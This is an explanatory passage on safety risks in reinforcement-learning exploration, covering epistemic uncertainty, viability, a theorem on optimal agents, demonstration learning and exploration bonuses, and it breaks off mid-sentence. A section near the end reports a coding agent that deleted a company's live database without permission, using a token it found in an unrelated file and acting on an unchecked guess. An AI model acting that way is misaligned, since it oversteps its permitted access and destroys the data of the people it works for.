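# Exploring Unknown Environment Dynamics: Safety Risks, Parameter Noise and Safe Exploration

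## How a learning agent explores and what it does not know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trying actions and observing how well they turn out. It receives a score rather than examples of correct behaviour, and it adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, language models, racing drones and walking robots in this way. The method poses a safety problem because a program that cannot yet predict what an action will do often has to take the action to find out, and in the physical world some actions cause damage.

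### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a four-legged robot has to learn to walk across a room. The program that controls it is the *agent*. Everything the agent cannot change at will is the *environment*, including the floor and the robot's own motors and joints.

About fifty times a second, the agent reads the *state* $s_t$, a description of the situation at step $t$ that here consists of the robot's joint angles, joint speeds and body tilt. It then sends an *action* $a_t$, which is one command for each of twelve motors, and receives a *reward* $r_t$, which is a single number. For this robot, the reward might be the distance it has just moved forward, minus a penalty if it has fallen. The agent's *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In the work discussed here, the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's weights. An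 *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. It lasts twenty seconds or until the robot falls, and then someone carries the robot back to the starting line.

The agent tries to maximise the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. The sum matters because actions have delayed effects. For example, lunging forward gains distance immediately but may cause a fall half a second later.

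The *dynamics* are the way the next state depends on the present state and the action, written $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. For the robot, they include gravity, the grip of its feet and the lag in its motors. The agent does not know the dynamics at first. Some agents learn a *dynamics model*, which predicts the dynamics, from data. Others adjust the policy directly from the rewards, without a model. Both kinds of agent need data about what actions do.

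### Why an agent has to explore

Suppose the robot has found a shuffle that earns 0.3 points a second. It once tried a trot, tripped, and earned 0.1. A *greedy* agent always takes the action with the best estimate so far, so it will shuffle forever, even if a practised trot would earn 1.5. Its estimate of the trot is too low, and only more trotting could correct it.

In a standard textbook simulation, a greedy learner settled on the best option in only about a third of 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten options each. In the rest, its first samples of the best option gave low rewards, and it never tried that option again. A learner that chose at random one time in ten usually found the best option. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this rule as $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, where $\epsilon$ is the probability of a random choice.

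Motor commands are continuous numbers, so for a robot the simplest counterpart is to nudge each command by a random amount:

$$a_t = \pi(s_t) + w_t, \qquad w_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

With Gaussian *action noise*, the policy outputs an action, a random generator draws a number for each motor from a bell curve of width $\sigma$, and the robot carries out the sum. Suppose commands range from −1 to 1, $\sigma = 0.2$, and the policy outputs 0.50 for the left front knee. If the draw is +0.13, the motor receives 0.63. If the same state comes up again and the draw is −0.31, the motor receives 0.19. When a noisy action leads to more reward than the agent expected, training moves the policy towards that action.

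A width of 0.2 is modest for one motor. About two thirds of the commands to the knee will lie between 0.30 and 0.70. But the robot has twelve motors, each with its own random draw. On any given step, there is about a 43% chance that at least one motor receives a command more than 0.4 away from what the policy proposed. That is about 21 of the fifty steps the robot takes each second. The width is also the same in every state, whether the robot is in the middle of a carpet or at the top of a staircase.

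*Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) used the value 0.2 for action noise when comparing it with parameter noise (random changes to the policy's weights). The paper, presented at a conference in 2018, is about exploration, not safety. It is easy to confuse with *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm and a robot hand.

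### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent can fail to predict the next state for two reasons, and they call for different responses.

*Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself. When the robot steps on loose gravel, its foot sometimes holds and sometimes slides, depending on how a few stones lie, and ten thousand more steps will not make the next one predictable. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data. If the robot has never stepped on wet tile, the agent cannot tell what will happen there, but the tile may behave quite regularly, and a few hundred steps could be enough to learn how. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by whether unlimited data would eliminate them. It would eliminate epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, which belongs to the dynamics.

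This difference matters a lot for safety. The agent can learn the odds of slipping on gravel and slow down accordingly, but it has no such odds for wet tile.

The standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an *ensemble*, several models of the same dynamics, and see how far they disagree. In the version that Frauenknecht and colleagues describe, each of $E$ neural networks learns from its own resampled copy of the data and predicts the next state as a bell curve. For a single quantity, such as body tilt, call the centre of network $e$'s curve $\mu_e$ and its width $\sigma_e$. The width is that network's estimate of the randomness in the environment. The disagreement is the scatter of the centres around their average $\bar\mu$:

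$$D = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} (\mu_e - \bar\mu)^2.$$

Plentiful data make all the networks predict nearly the same thing, but where there are no data, each network extrapolates differently and the predictions diverge. In the following table, with invented numbers, five networks predict how many degrees the robot's body will tilt after one step.

| Surface | Robot's experience | Predicted tilt (five networks) | Disagreement, √D | Width of each curve |
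|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | Thousands of steps | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Gravel | Thousands of steps | 3.0, 3.2, 2.9, 3.1, 2.8 | 0.14 | 4.0 |
| Wet tile | None | 1, 9, 4, −3, 14 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

The variance of the combined prediction is $D$ plus the average of the $\sigma_e^2$. The overall spread is therefore about 4 degrees on gravel and 6 on tile, so an agent that looked only at the total would rate gravel as nearly as unfamiliar as tile, although it has walked on gravel thousands of times. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of this confusion wherever the amount of noise varies from state to state. An agent has to keep the two terms separate to tell what it could still learn.

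Disagreement is only a proxy for prediction error, though. *Biased Dreams* (2026) notes that agreement indicates an accurate model assuming the networks are flexible enough to represent the real dynamics; networks that share a limitation can agree and all be wrong. Evidence also suggests that disagreement becomes a less reliable guide to error farther from the data, where a warning would be most useful. In one family of models, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that disagreement ranked prediction errors fairly well in situations typical of the task (a correlation of 0.68) but hardly at all in situations produced by random behaviour (0.03).

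### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as learning policies that perform well and respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" matters because a policy can be safe in deployment even if the process of learning it was not. A robot that falls four hundred times in training and never afterwards has a safe finished policy, but whether it learned safely depends on whether those falls hurt anyone or damaged anything.

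The difference is easy to write down. Let $\pi_n$ be the policy that the agent runs in episode $n$, let $C(\pi)$ be the total harm to expect from a policy under the real dynamics, and let $d$ be the most harm that the designers will accept. Safety of the finished policy requires $C(\pi_{\text{final}}) \le d$. Safety during learning requires

$$C(\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for every } n = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

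and so it covers episode zero, when the agent has seen least. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who state the requirement in this form, point out that many algorithms for learning under safety constraints meet only the weaker version: they are safe once learning has converged and may break the constraints on the way there.

People near the robot care about the stronger version. Ray, Achiam and Amodei write in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a robot that interacts with humans should never injure them while exploring. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments for this problem, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience any.

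Avoiding violations during training can conflict with learning a safe final policy. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats these two aims and high reward as separate goals, and explains the conflict. An action can look dangerous merely because the agent has little data on it, and the agent can only find out that it is safe by trying it. A very cautious learner therefore has few accidents but may never discover a better route, which could be faster, safer or both. For example, a walking robot that always avoids a wet tile won't slip on it, but it won't know how to cross the tile when there is no other route.

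### What a simulator postpones

Engineers usually train the robot in simulation first, where a fall does no damage. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes how modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time. Engineers then copy the finished policy onto the physical machine. This works very well for many tasks. The survey's examples include robust walking over rough terrain and drones that beat human champions at racing.

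But the policy has learned the simulator's dynamics, which differ from the robot's, sometimes in mundane ways. A motor's torque depends on battery voltage, which drops under load. Most simulators don't model the battery, so a hard push produces less force on the real robot than in simulation. Simulators also often treat a foot on the ground as a single point with a simple friction law, but real materials deform and real friction changes with speed. Joints wear and motors heat up, so even a simulator that once matched the robot may not match it months later.

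Aljalbout and colleagues define the *dynamics gap* as the average distance between the simulator's predicted next state and the actual one, over the states and actions that occur on the real robot. Nobody can therefore measure the gap for a new policy without running it on the robot, because the policy may reach states where no one has compared the two. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends replaying identical commands in simulation and on hardware and comparing the responses. It also warns that feedback amplifies any gap. A small error in the robot's position leads the policy to choose a different action, which increases the error, and so on.

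Training reinforces whatever earns reward in the simulator, so a policy may score well by exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics. Aljalbout and colleagues note that transferring such a policy to a real robot can endanger the robot, its surroundings and any people nearby.

A policy that is safe in simulation can be unsafe on hardware. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested policies trained purely in simulation on a remote-controlled race car (five trials) and a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot (ten trials). Policies trained with domain randomisation, the common precaution of training across many simulators with different physical settings, met the safety limit in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on both machines. The number of trials is small, but there is a plausible explanation: averaging over simulated worlds can underestimate the danger in the real one. The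 paper's own method, which penalised actions whose results differed between the simulated worlds, stayed within the limit on both machines.

A policy moved from a simulator to a real machine can also become unsafe while still succeeding at its task. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) makes this point about robot manipulation, where a policy may rely on a safety assumption that held only in the simulator. An engineer who checks only whether the robot still does its job would miss the problem.

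So the first steps on hardware are exploration again, even with the random noise switched off. Vignola and colleagues argue that every interaction with the environment is exploratory whenever the dynamics are uncertain. Frauenknecht and colleagues observe that building a simulator that is both fast and accurate is laborious, and sometimes impossible for tasks that involve a lot of physical contact. They describe an alternative that uses an ensemble learned from the real machine's data. With it, a small self-balancing unicycle robot called the Mini Wheelbot learned to race after 11 minutes of real-world interaction and clearly beat a conventional controller. In that set-up, the physical robot collects each new round of data using a policy that has just changed.

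## How exploration leads to damage that cannot be undone

When the walking robot falls, someone carries it back to the starting line and the next episode begins. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can recover in this way. This assumption, called *ergodicity*, is that under a suitable policy the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an ergodic environment contains no real danger, because the agent can recover from every mistake. The assumption can fail in a real building, where a robot that falls down a stairwell and breaks a leg cannot walk back up.

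### States that are already lost

A *failure state* is one that the agent must never enter, such as a collision or a fall. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, count every other state as safe, but add that some safe states lead inevitably to failure. For example, a robot that has tipped too far over the edge of a stair may not have hit anything yet, but no motor command can stop it from falling.

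They therefore aim to keep the agent in *viable* states, from which some policy can still avoid failure. If $\mathcal{S}_S$ is the set of safe states, the set of viable states is

$$\mathcal{S}_V = \left\{ s : \text{there is a policy } \pi \text{ with } \mathbb{P}_\pi\left[S_t \in \mathcal{S}_S \text{ for all } t \le T \mid S_0 = s\right] \ge 1 - \delta \right\}.$$

A state is viable if at least one policy starting from it avoids failure throughout the next $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. The horizon $T$ is finite because Eisele and colleagues allow random disturbances of any size, and given infinite time, one would be large enough to knock over any robot.

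The definition only requires that a rescuing policy exists, so an agent that has not learned it can still fail from a viable state. The agent may also survive from some states outside the set. With $\delta = 0.01$, a state from which the best policy survives 95% of the time is not viable.

Now take a car that drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a wall 15 m away. It can brake but not steer. Under full braking it stops after a distance of

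$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road, and $g$ is 9.81 m/s².

| Friction | Braking distance | Result of full braking from 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (dry road) | 7.3 m | Stops 7.7 m short of the wall |
| 0.34 | 15.0 m | Stops just at the wall |
| 0.2 (slippery road) | 25.5 m | Hits the wall at 6.4 m/s |

In every row, the car has the same position and speed, and nothing has gone wrong yet. On the dry road its state is viable. On the slippery road it lost its last chance to stop about a second ago, when it was 25.5 m from the wall.

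Viability depends on the dynamics as well as the state, so an agent that does not know the friction cannot tell which row it is in, however accurately it measures the distance. Suppose it assigns 80% probability to the dry road and 20% to the slippery one. The car then has a one in five chance of hitting the wall whatever it does. A calculation using the average friction of 0.6 misses this risk, because it gives a braking distance of 8.5 m, which is comfortably short of the wall.

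The agent could measure the friction by braking, but it has to brake harder than about 2 m/s² to notice a difference between the two roads. Slowing down at 1 m/s² takes a friction coefficient of only about 0.1, which both roads provide. The agent can brake hard enough safely 40 m from the wall, but at 15 m it learns the friction too late.

The horizon also has to be long enough to include the failure. On the slippery road, the car reaches the wall after 1.8 seconds of full braking, which is 90 steps if the agent acts fifty times a second. If the agent looks only 50 steps ahead, it finds no failure and classes the state as viable. With a horizon of 100 steps, it would class the state as lost.

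### How small risks add up

Even a viable state carries a failure probability of up to $\delta$, and an agent that explores takes its chances again and again. Suppose the walking robot has a one-in-a-million chance of a ruinous fall on each step. An episode of twenty seconds has a thousand steps, so the chance per episode is about $p = 0.001$, or 0.1%. If the risk stays the same and episodes are independent, then over $N = 10{,}000$ episodes

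$$\text{expected failures} = Np = 10, \qquad \mathbb{P}(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^N \approx 99.995\%.$$

The chance of at least one failure passes 50% after 693 episodes. The figure of ten assumes that someone repairs the robot each time. If the first fall destroys it, the robot will last about a thousand episodes on average and never complete most of the training. To keep the chance of any failure in 10,000 episodes to 1%, the engineers would need to reduce the risk per episode to about one in a million.

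This exposes a weakness in the earlier condition for safe learning, $C(\pi_n) \le d$ for every episode $n$. If $C$ is the probability of a ruinous fall and $d$ is 0.001, an agent can meet the condition in all 10,000 episodes and still have an expected total of up to ten such falls. Eisele and colleagues plot the running total of failures over training, which makes this accumulation visible.

The risk may decrease as the agent learns, and the chance that the robot ever has a ruinous fall then depends on how quickly it decreases. If the risk in episode $n$ is $0.001/n^2$, the risks over an endless run add up to about 0.0016, so the robot will probably never have a ruinous fall. If the risk is $0.001/n$, the total grows without limit, and a ruinous fall is eventually certain if the episodes are independent. It may take an extremely long time, though, because the total is only about 0.01 after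 10,000 episodes.

### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues proved that an *asymptotically optimal* learner cannot let its risks shrink toward zero while danger remains within reach. Such a learner eventually does as well as is possible from its current position, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Their setting has no episodes and nobody to reset the learner, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

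Write $h_{<t}$ for everything that has happened before step $t$. The value $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from then on in environment $\nu$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve. Strong asymptotic optimality requires that, with probability 1,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{in every computable environment } \nu.$$

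The weak version requires only that the running average of this gap goes to zero. Neither version penalizes an agent for past mistakes. An agent in a pit it cannot escape counts as optimal, since no policy would do better from there.

The theorem's only assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven, is that no course of action has a value that approaches 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward, even infinitely often, but it never reaches a position where near-perfect rewards are permanently guaranteed.

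An event $E$ is *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable situation recurs for ever from which a particular computable course of action lasting $k$ steps would cause $E$ with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$. By the theorem, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The paper's title refers to the case where $E$ is the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer reach that event "incapacitated". For a weakly optimal agent, the conclusion is slightly weaker: either $E$ happens, or the share of time the agent spends in situations from which it could cause $E$ tends to zero.

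The proof can be followed with a robot that often stands at the top of a staircase and usually survives a fall.

1. Suppose the robot steps off the top stair 99 times and then never does it again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the hundredth step off the stair, and then pays the maximum reward for ever. This environment is computable, so the guarantee of optimality has to hold there too.
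3. The robot never takes the hundredth step, so it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both environments. By the No Heaven assumption, its value stays below 1 by some margin. But in the second environment, every time it stands at the top of the stairs, it could have a value of 1 by stepping off. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.
4. The same reasoning works for any number in place of 100, so the robot must step off the stair infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma, and extend it by induction from single actions to sequences of any length.
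5. Now choose a course of action that destroys the robot with probability at least $\varepsilon$. After $n$ separate attempts, the chance that it still exists is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero.

Step 5 applies the same arithmetic as for the 10,000 episodes, continued indefinitely. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually has to test such possibilities.

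### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not imply that every such agent destroys itself, because destruction may instead become inaccessible, which can be harmless. A chess program cannot destroy itself, and Cohen and colleagues agree that nobody would call it incapacitated. But they argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, almost any useful ability can also do damage. A robot that could not break itself would not be able to do much. This is plausible, but the proof does not establish it. The theorem also sets no time limit, so destruction could be a million years away.

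More importantly, the result depends on a guarantee that covers every computable environment, including absurd ones in which the hundredth fall leads to paradise. If designers rule out such environments in advance, the proof no longer holds. Almost no practical algorithm has such a broad guarantee. Cohen and colleagues note that even random exploration can fall short of it, because an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ may miss features that appear only at exponentially growing intervals.

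Simpler explorers are not necessarily safe either. Suppose an agent has finitely many actions and, at every step, picks one at random with probability 10%. It will try every short sequence of actions infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring, so step 5 applies to it too. The danger comes from exploration that never dies down, whether or not the agent is guaranteed to be optimal.

An agent with a weaker guarantee can stop exploring. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward given its prior beliefs about all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which an agent of this type stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that tries the second action once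 at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date never comes is at least 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent sticks with the first action. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep exploring. However, the theorem does not show that such an agent is safe, since it can still walk off the stairs because it wrongly expects a reward at the bottom.

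Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for something less than asymptotic optimality. They list existing approaches, such as penalising risk, exploring in simulation and taking only actions from which the agent can probably return. They also construct an agent called Mentee, which leaves the exploring to a mentor, such as a human pilot. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes whatever action looks best. Provided that Mentee doesn't become ever more far-sighted, it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero.

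Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and higher than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test was very small, and it favoured Mentee, the only agent with access to a mentor who knew where the traps were. Mentee's exploration is safe only if the mentor is careful, and even then Mentee can enter a trap when it is not exploring, if it acts on a mistaken prediction.

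### Demonstrations instead of deliberate exploration

Robot researchers had reached a similar conclusion much earlier, from experience with a helicopter. In 2005, a leading family of algorithms for unknown dynamics was based on E³, which divides its time between policies that seek reward and policies that deliberately steer towards states where the dynamics model is still inaccurate. E³ provably finds a near-optimal policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states. Later agents often explore uncertain states because they receive a bonus reward for uncertainty.

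Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that E³ could not be used on a real helicopter because it would deliberately fly into the states that are least well modelled, including those in which the helicopter crashes. In a chemical plant, they wrote, the same strategy might cause an explosion. Exploring an aircraft's limits can also be unsafe with a human at the controls. Abbeel and Ng's first crash had happened while a human pilot was doing this. He moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges, which strained the rotor head until it disintegrated in mid-air.

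In their alternative, a pilot first demonstrates the task. The algorithm fits a dynamics model to the recorded flight, computes the best policy under that model, and tests it on the real helicopter. If the policy does about as well as the pilot, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the new flight data to the rest, refits the model and tries again. Every policy it flies is its current best attempt at the task, and it never takes actions just to explore.

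It may seem surprising that this works, since the agent could get stuck with a wrong model, like the robot that never gave trotting a second chance. The demonstration prevents this. For a policy $\pi$ that runs for $H$ steps, Abbeel and Ng bound the difference between its real total reward $U(\pi)$ and the total that the model predicts, $\hat U(\pi)$:

$$|U(\pi) - \hat U(\pi)| \le H^2 \varepsilon R_{\max} + \eta H R_{\max}.$$

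Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest one-step reward, $\varepsilon$ is the largest model error on a set of well-modelled states and actions, and $\eta$ is the probability that the policy leaves that set. After enough demonstrations, the model is accurate wherever the pilot goes, so it predicts the pilot's score correctly. The algorithm can always choose the pilot's policy, so it picks a different one only if the model predicts a score at least as high. If the real score is clearly lower, the model must have been wrong about the new policy, and by the inequality that policy must have visited poorly modelled states. The flight has then produced data about those states. This can happen only a limited number of times before no poorly modelled states remain, so the algorithm eventually matches the pilot to within any chosen margin.

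The guarantee covers the final score, not the flights along the way. The argument relies on some of those flights going badly, because a failed attempt helps by taking the helicopter into states that the model got wrong. The proof also assumes that another trial can follow, which a crash might prevent. Abbeel and Ng rely on experience for the claim that reward-seeking policies are gentler in practice. They had flown many dozens of these policies, and none had deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as the pilot had, though this does not mean that none had crashed.

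The proof also requires far more demonstrations than is practical. For a toy problem with ten states, two actions and ten steps, the formula requires more than ten trillion demonstrations to come within about a tenth of the maximum score with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure and a poor guide to how many a real helicopter needs.

The argument for avoiding parts of the state space has held up better than the numbers. If an agent only has to match a competent pilot, it can leave large parts of the state space unexplored, including most of those that lead to a crash. But it may never discover a manoeuvre much better than the pilot's, because it has no incentive to look for one.

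### A deleted database

Software agents can do damage too when they act without knowing the consequences. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the live data, which was gone within about nine seconds.

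The company's founder and the provider agree on this outline. Crane, the founder, adds in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. He had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens were available, but admits that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

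None of these accounts shows that the agent was exploring. Crane and Abdelwahab both describe an attempted repair, and neither mentions the agent testing what a deletion would do. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. A language model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused that behaviour. But whatever the cause, the agent took a drastic action without establishing what its effect would be.

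The damage turned out to be reversible, but Crane did not know this at the time. He had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and his customers spent a Saturday handing out cars without recent booking records. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and it restored the data within half an hour of its chief executive making contact with Crane. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and the company has since extended the delay to requests from programs, which leaves time to undo a deletion if an agent guesses wrong about its effects.

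Similar cases appear in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, for which Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 problem reports on the public pages of coding tools and models and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary use. In 134 of them, an agent carried out a destructive operation without permission, such as permanently deleting code or data. More than 65% of the 547 arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration, the kind of work in which an agent changes a system to get past an obstacle. People report failures far more readily than uneventful sessions, so these numbers do not give a failure rate. Al Hasan and Biswas also classified the agents' visible actions rather than their aims, so the counts do not distinguish experiments from careless repairs.

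## Why agents are drawn to uncertain regions and misjudge them

Abbeel and Ng's helicopter never took an action just to explore. Many later methods instead reward agents for visiting states they cannot yet predict. Agents also reach such states without that reward, because an agent that plans in a learned model tends to choose plans whose results the model overestimates.

### A bonus for uncertainty

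Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, use a simple form of this reward. After each episode, their agent refits a dynamics model, which supplies an average prediction of the next state and a measure of epistemic uncertainty, $\sigma_n(s,a)$. The agent then simulates possible policies under the average prediction and picks the policy $\pi_n$ with the highest score:

$$\hat J_n(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda_n\, \sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

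The weight $\lambda_n$ sets how much reward a unit of uncertainty is worth. The agent is greedy when $\lambda_n$ is zero, but when $\lambda_n$ is very large, the agent ignores the task and goes wherever its model is most uncertain.

This approach is known as *optimism*, because the agent treats an uncertain option as though it will turn out well. To see why it speeds learning, let $J(\pi)$ be the true total reward of a policy and $\pi^*$ the best policy. Sukhija and colleagues prove that, if the dynamics are smooth enough and $\lambda_n$ is large enough, then with high probability $\hat J_n(\pi) \ge J(\pi)$ for every policy. Since $\pi_n$ has the highest score of all,

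$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_n) \;\le\; \hat J_n(\pi_n) - J(\pi_n).$$

The left side is what the agent loses in this episode by not knowing the best policy. The right side is how far the chosen policy falls short of its score. This shortfall can be large only if the policy passed through uncertain states, so a bad episode always produces data about something the agent did not know. The helicopter algorithm relied on similar reasoning but needed a pilot's demonstration to start from.

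The bonus made a large difference when a remote-controlled car had to learn a parking manoeuvre with a drift and received almost no reward until it was close to succeeding. With the bonus, the car learned the manoeuvre in 20 episodes. Without it, the same algorithm worked in one of five attempts, and in the others the car ended up staying at its starting position. In simulation, the two versions did about equally well when the reward gave steady guidance, so the bonus matters mainly when rewards are rare.

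### A route with a hidden loss

Suppose a delivery robot knows a route worth 10. Its model predicts that another route, which it has never taken, is worth 8, with an uncertainty of 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the untried route scores $8 + 3 = 11$, so the robot takes it.

This is often sensible, because the possible gain lasts while the possible loss is small and temporary. If the new route is worth 14, the robot gains 4 on every later trip. If it is worth 8, the robot soon gives up. For example, if the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of trips, from 3 to 2.1 to 1.7, the score falls from 11 to 10.1 to 9.7, and the robot returns to the old route after two trips, having lost 4 in total.

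Now suppose the prediction omits a 5% chance that the trip ends in a loss of 200 instead of a gain of 8. The true expected value is

$$0.95 \times 8 + 0.05 \times (-200) = -2.4.$$

Each trip is now 12.4 worse than the known route on average. The robot has a 9.75% chance of incurring the loss over two trips. Otherwise, it goes back to its old route after two ordinary trips, with no evidence that it was ever in danger.

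Optimism guarantees only that the agent does not underestimate an option, and that holds here, since 11 is higher than −2.4. A cautious agent would subtract the uncertainty instead, score the new route at 5, and stay on the old one. That would be the right choice, but a score of 5 is still much too high. The uncertainty would have to be at least 10.4 for 8 minus the uncertainty to be a true lower limit. With that more accurate figure, the optimistic agent would score the route at 18.4. Better estimates of uncertainty can therefore make an optimistic agent more likely to take the dangerous route, even though they make a cautious agent safer.

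Sukhija and colleagues' theory also measures only lost reward, so it treats a loss of 200 as one bad episode, even if the robot has fallen into a canal and cannot start another episode.

### Mistaking randomness for novelty

A bonus works as intended only if it measures epistemic uncertainty. Many bonuses measure something cheaper, such as how badly the model predicted the last observation. For a single quantity with random variation of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

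$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{error}^2\right] = (\text{error of the model's average prediction})^2 + \sigma^2.$$

More data reduces the first term but not the second. Suppose the walking robot's body tilt varies randomly with a standard deviation of 4 degrees on gravel and 1 degree on wet tile. Once the robot has learned both surfaces, its expected squared error is about 16 on gravel and 1 on tile. If it were rewarded for prediction error, it would keep returning to the gravel, where its footing is less reliable and it has nothing left to learn.

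Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after an imagined agent that stops exploring a maze because it has found a television showing static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) attributes it to confusing aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), half of a simulated world showed random pixels. An agent with a bonus for visiting rarely visited places still spent about 41% of late training in that half, because the bonus fell at the same rate whether or not the agent could learn anything there. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent that had a novelty bonus with one that pursued goals. The agent with the bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the noise. But the noise lowered its success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-pursuing agent, so an agent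 can waste time on noise and still complete its task.

The distraction can also keep an agent from getting information it needs. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently disables a display of random digits and colours. They prove that every policy that maximises a standard reward for surprising observations skips the inspection and keeps the display. So does every policy that maximises a common bonus for rare observations, if the bonus is added up over 64 steps or more. They built the example to make these rewards fail, but it shows that better optimisation won't solve the problem, because the agents already maximise their reward.

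Noise should, if anything, reduce the exploration bonus. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) proves this for an agent that repeatedly chooses among options and observes each result imperfectly. An agent with a clear signal can copy any strategy available to an agent with a noisy one by adding noise to its own signal, so exploring the clearer option is worth at least as much.

Hou and colleagues reward the agent for learning progress, measured as the error expected from the previous version of its model minus the error of the present version. On gravel, this difference is about zero because the error stays the same however much the agent practises. On wet tile, it is positive until the agent has learned the surface. This solves the television problem but does not make exploration safe, because the robot makes progress by stepping on the tile whether or not it falls.

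### How planning finds a model's errors

An agent without an exploration bonus can also be misled. Suppose it compares 100 plans that are all worth 10, and its model misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3. The highest prediction will be about 17.5 on average. The agent chooses that plan and gets 10. The model is right on average, but choosing the highest prediction selects the plan it overestimates most.

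This is called *model exploitation*. In their 2026 paper, Frauenknecht and colleagues describe it with an inequality between the true return $\eta(\pi)$, meaning the expected discounted reward, and the return under the model, $\hat\eta(\pi)$:

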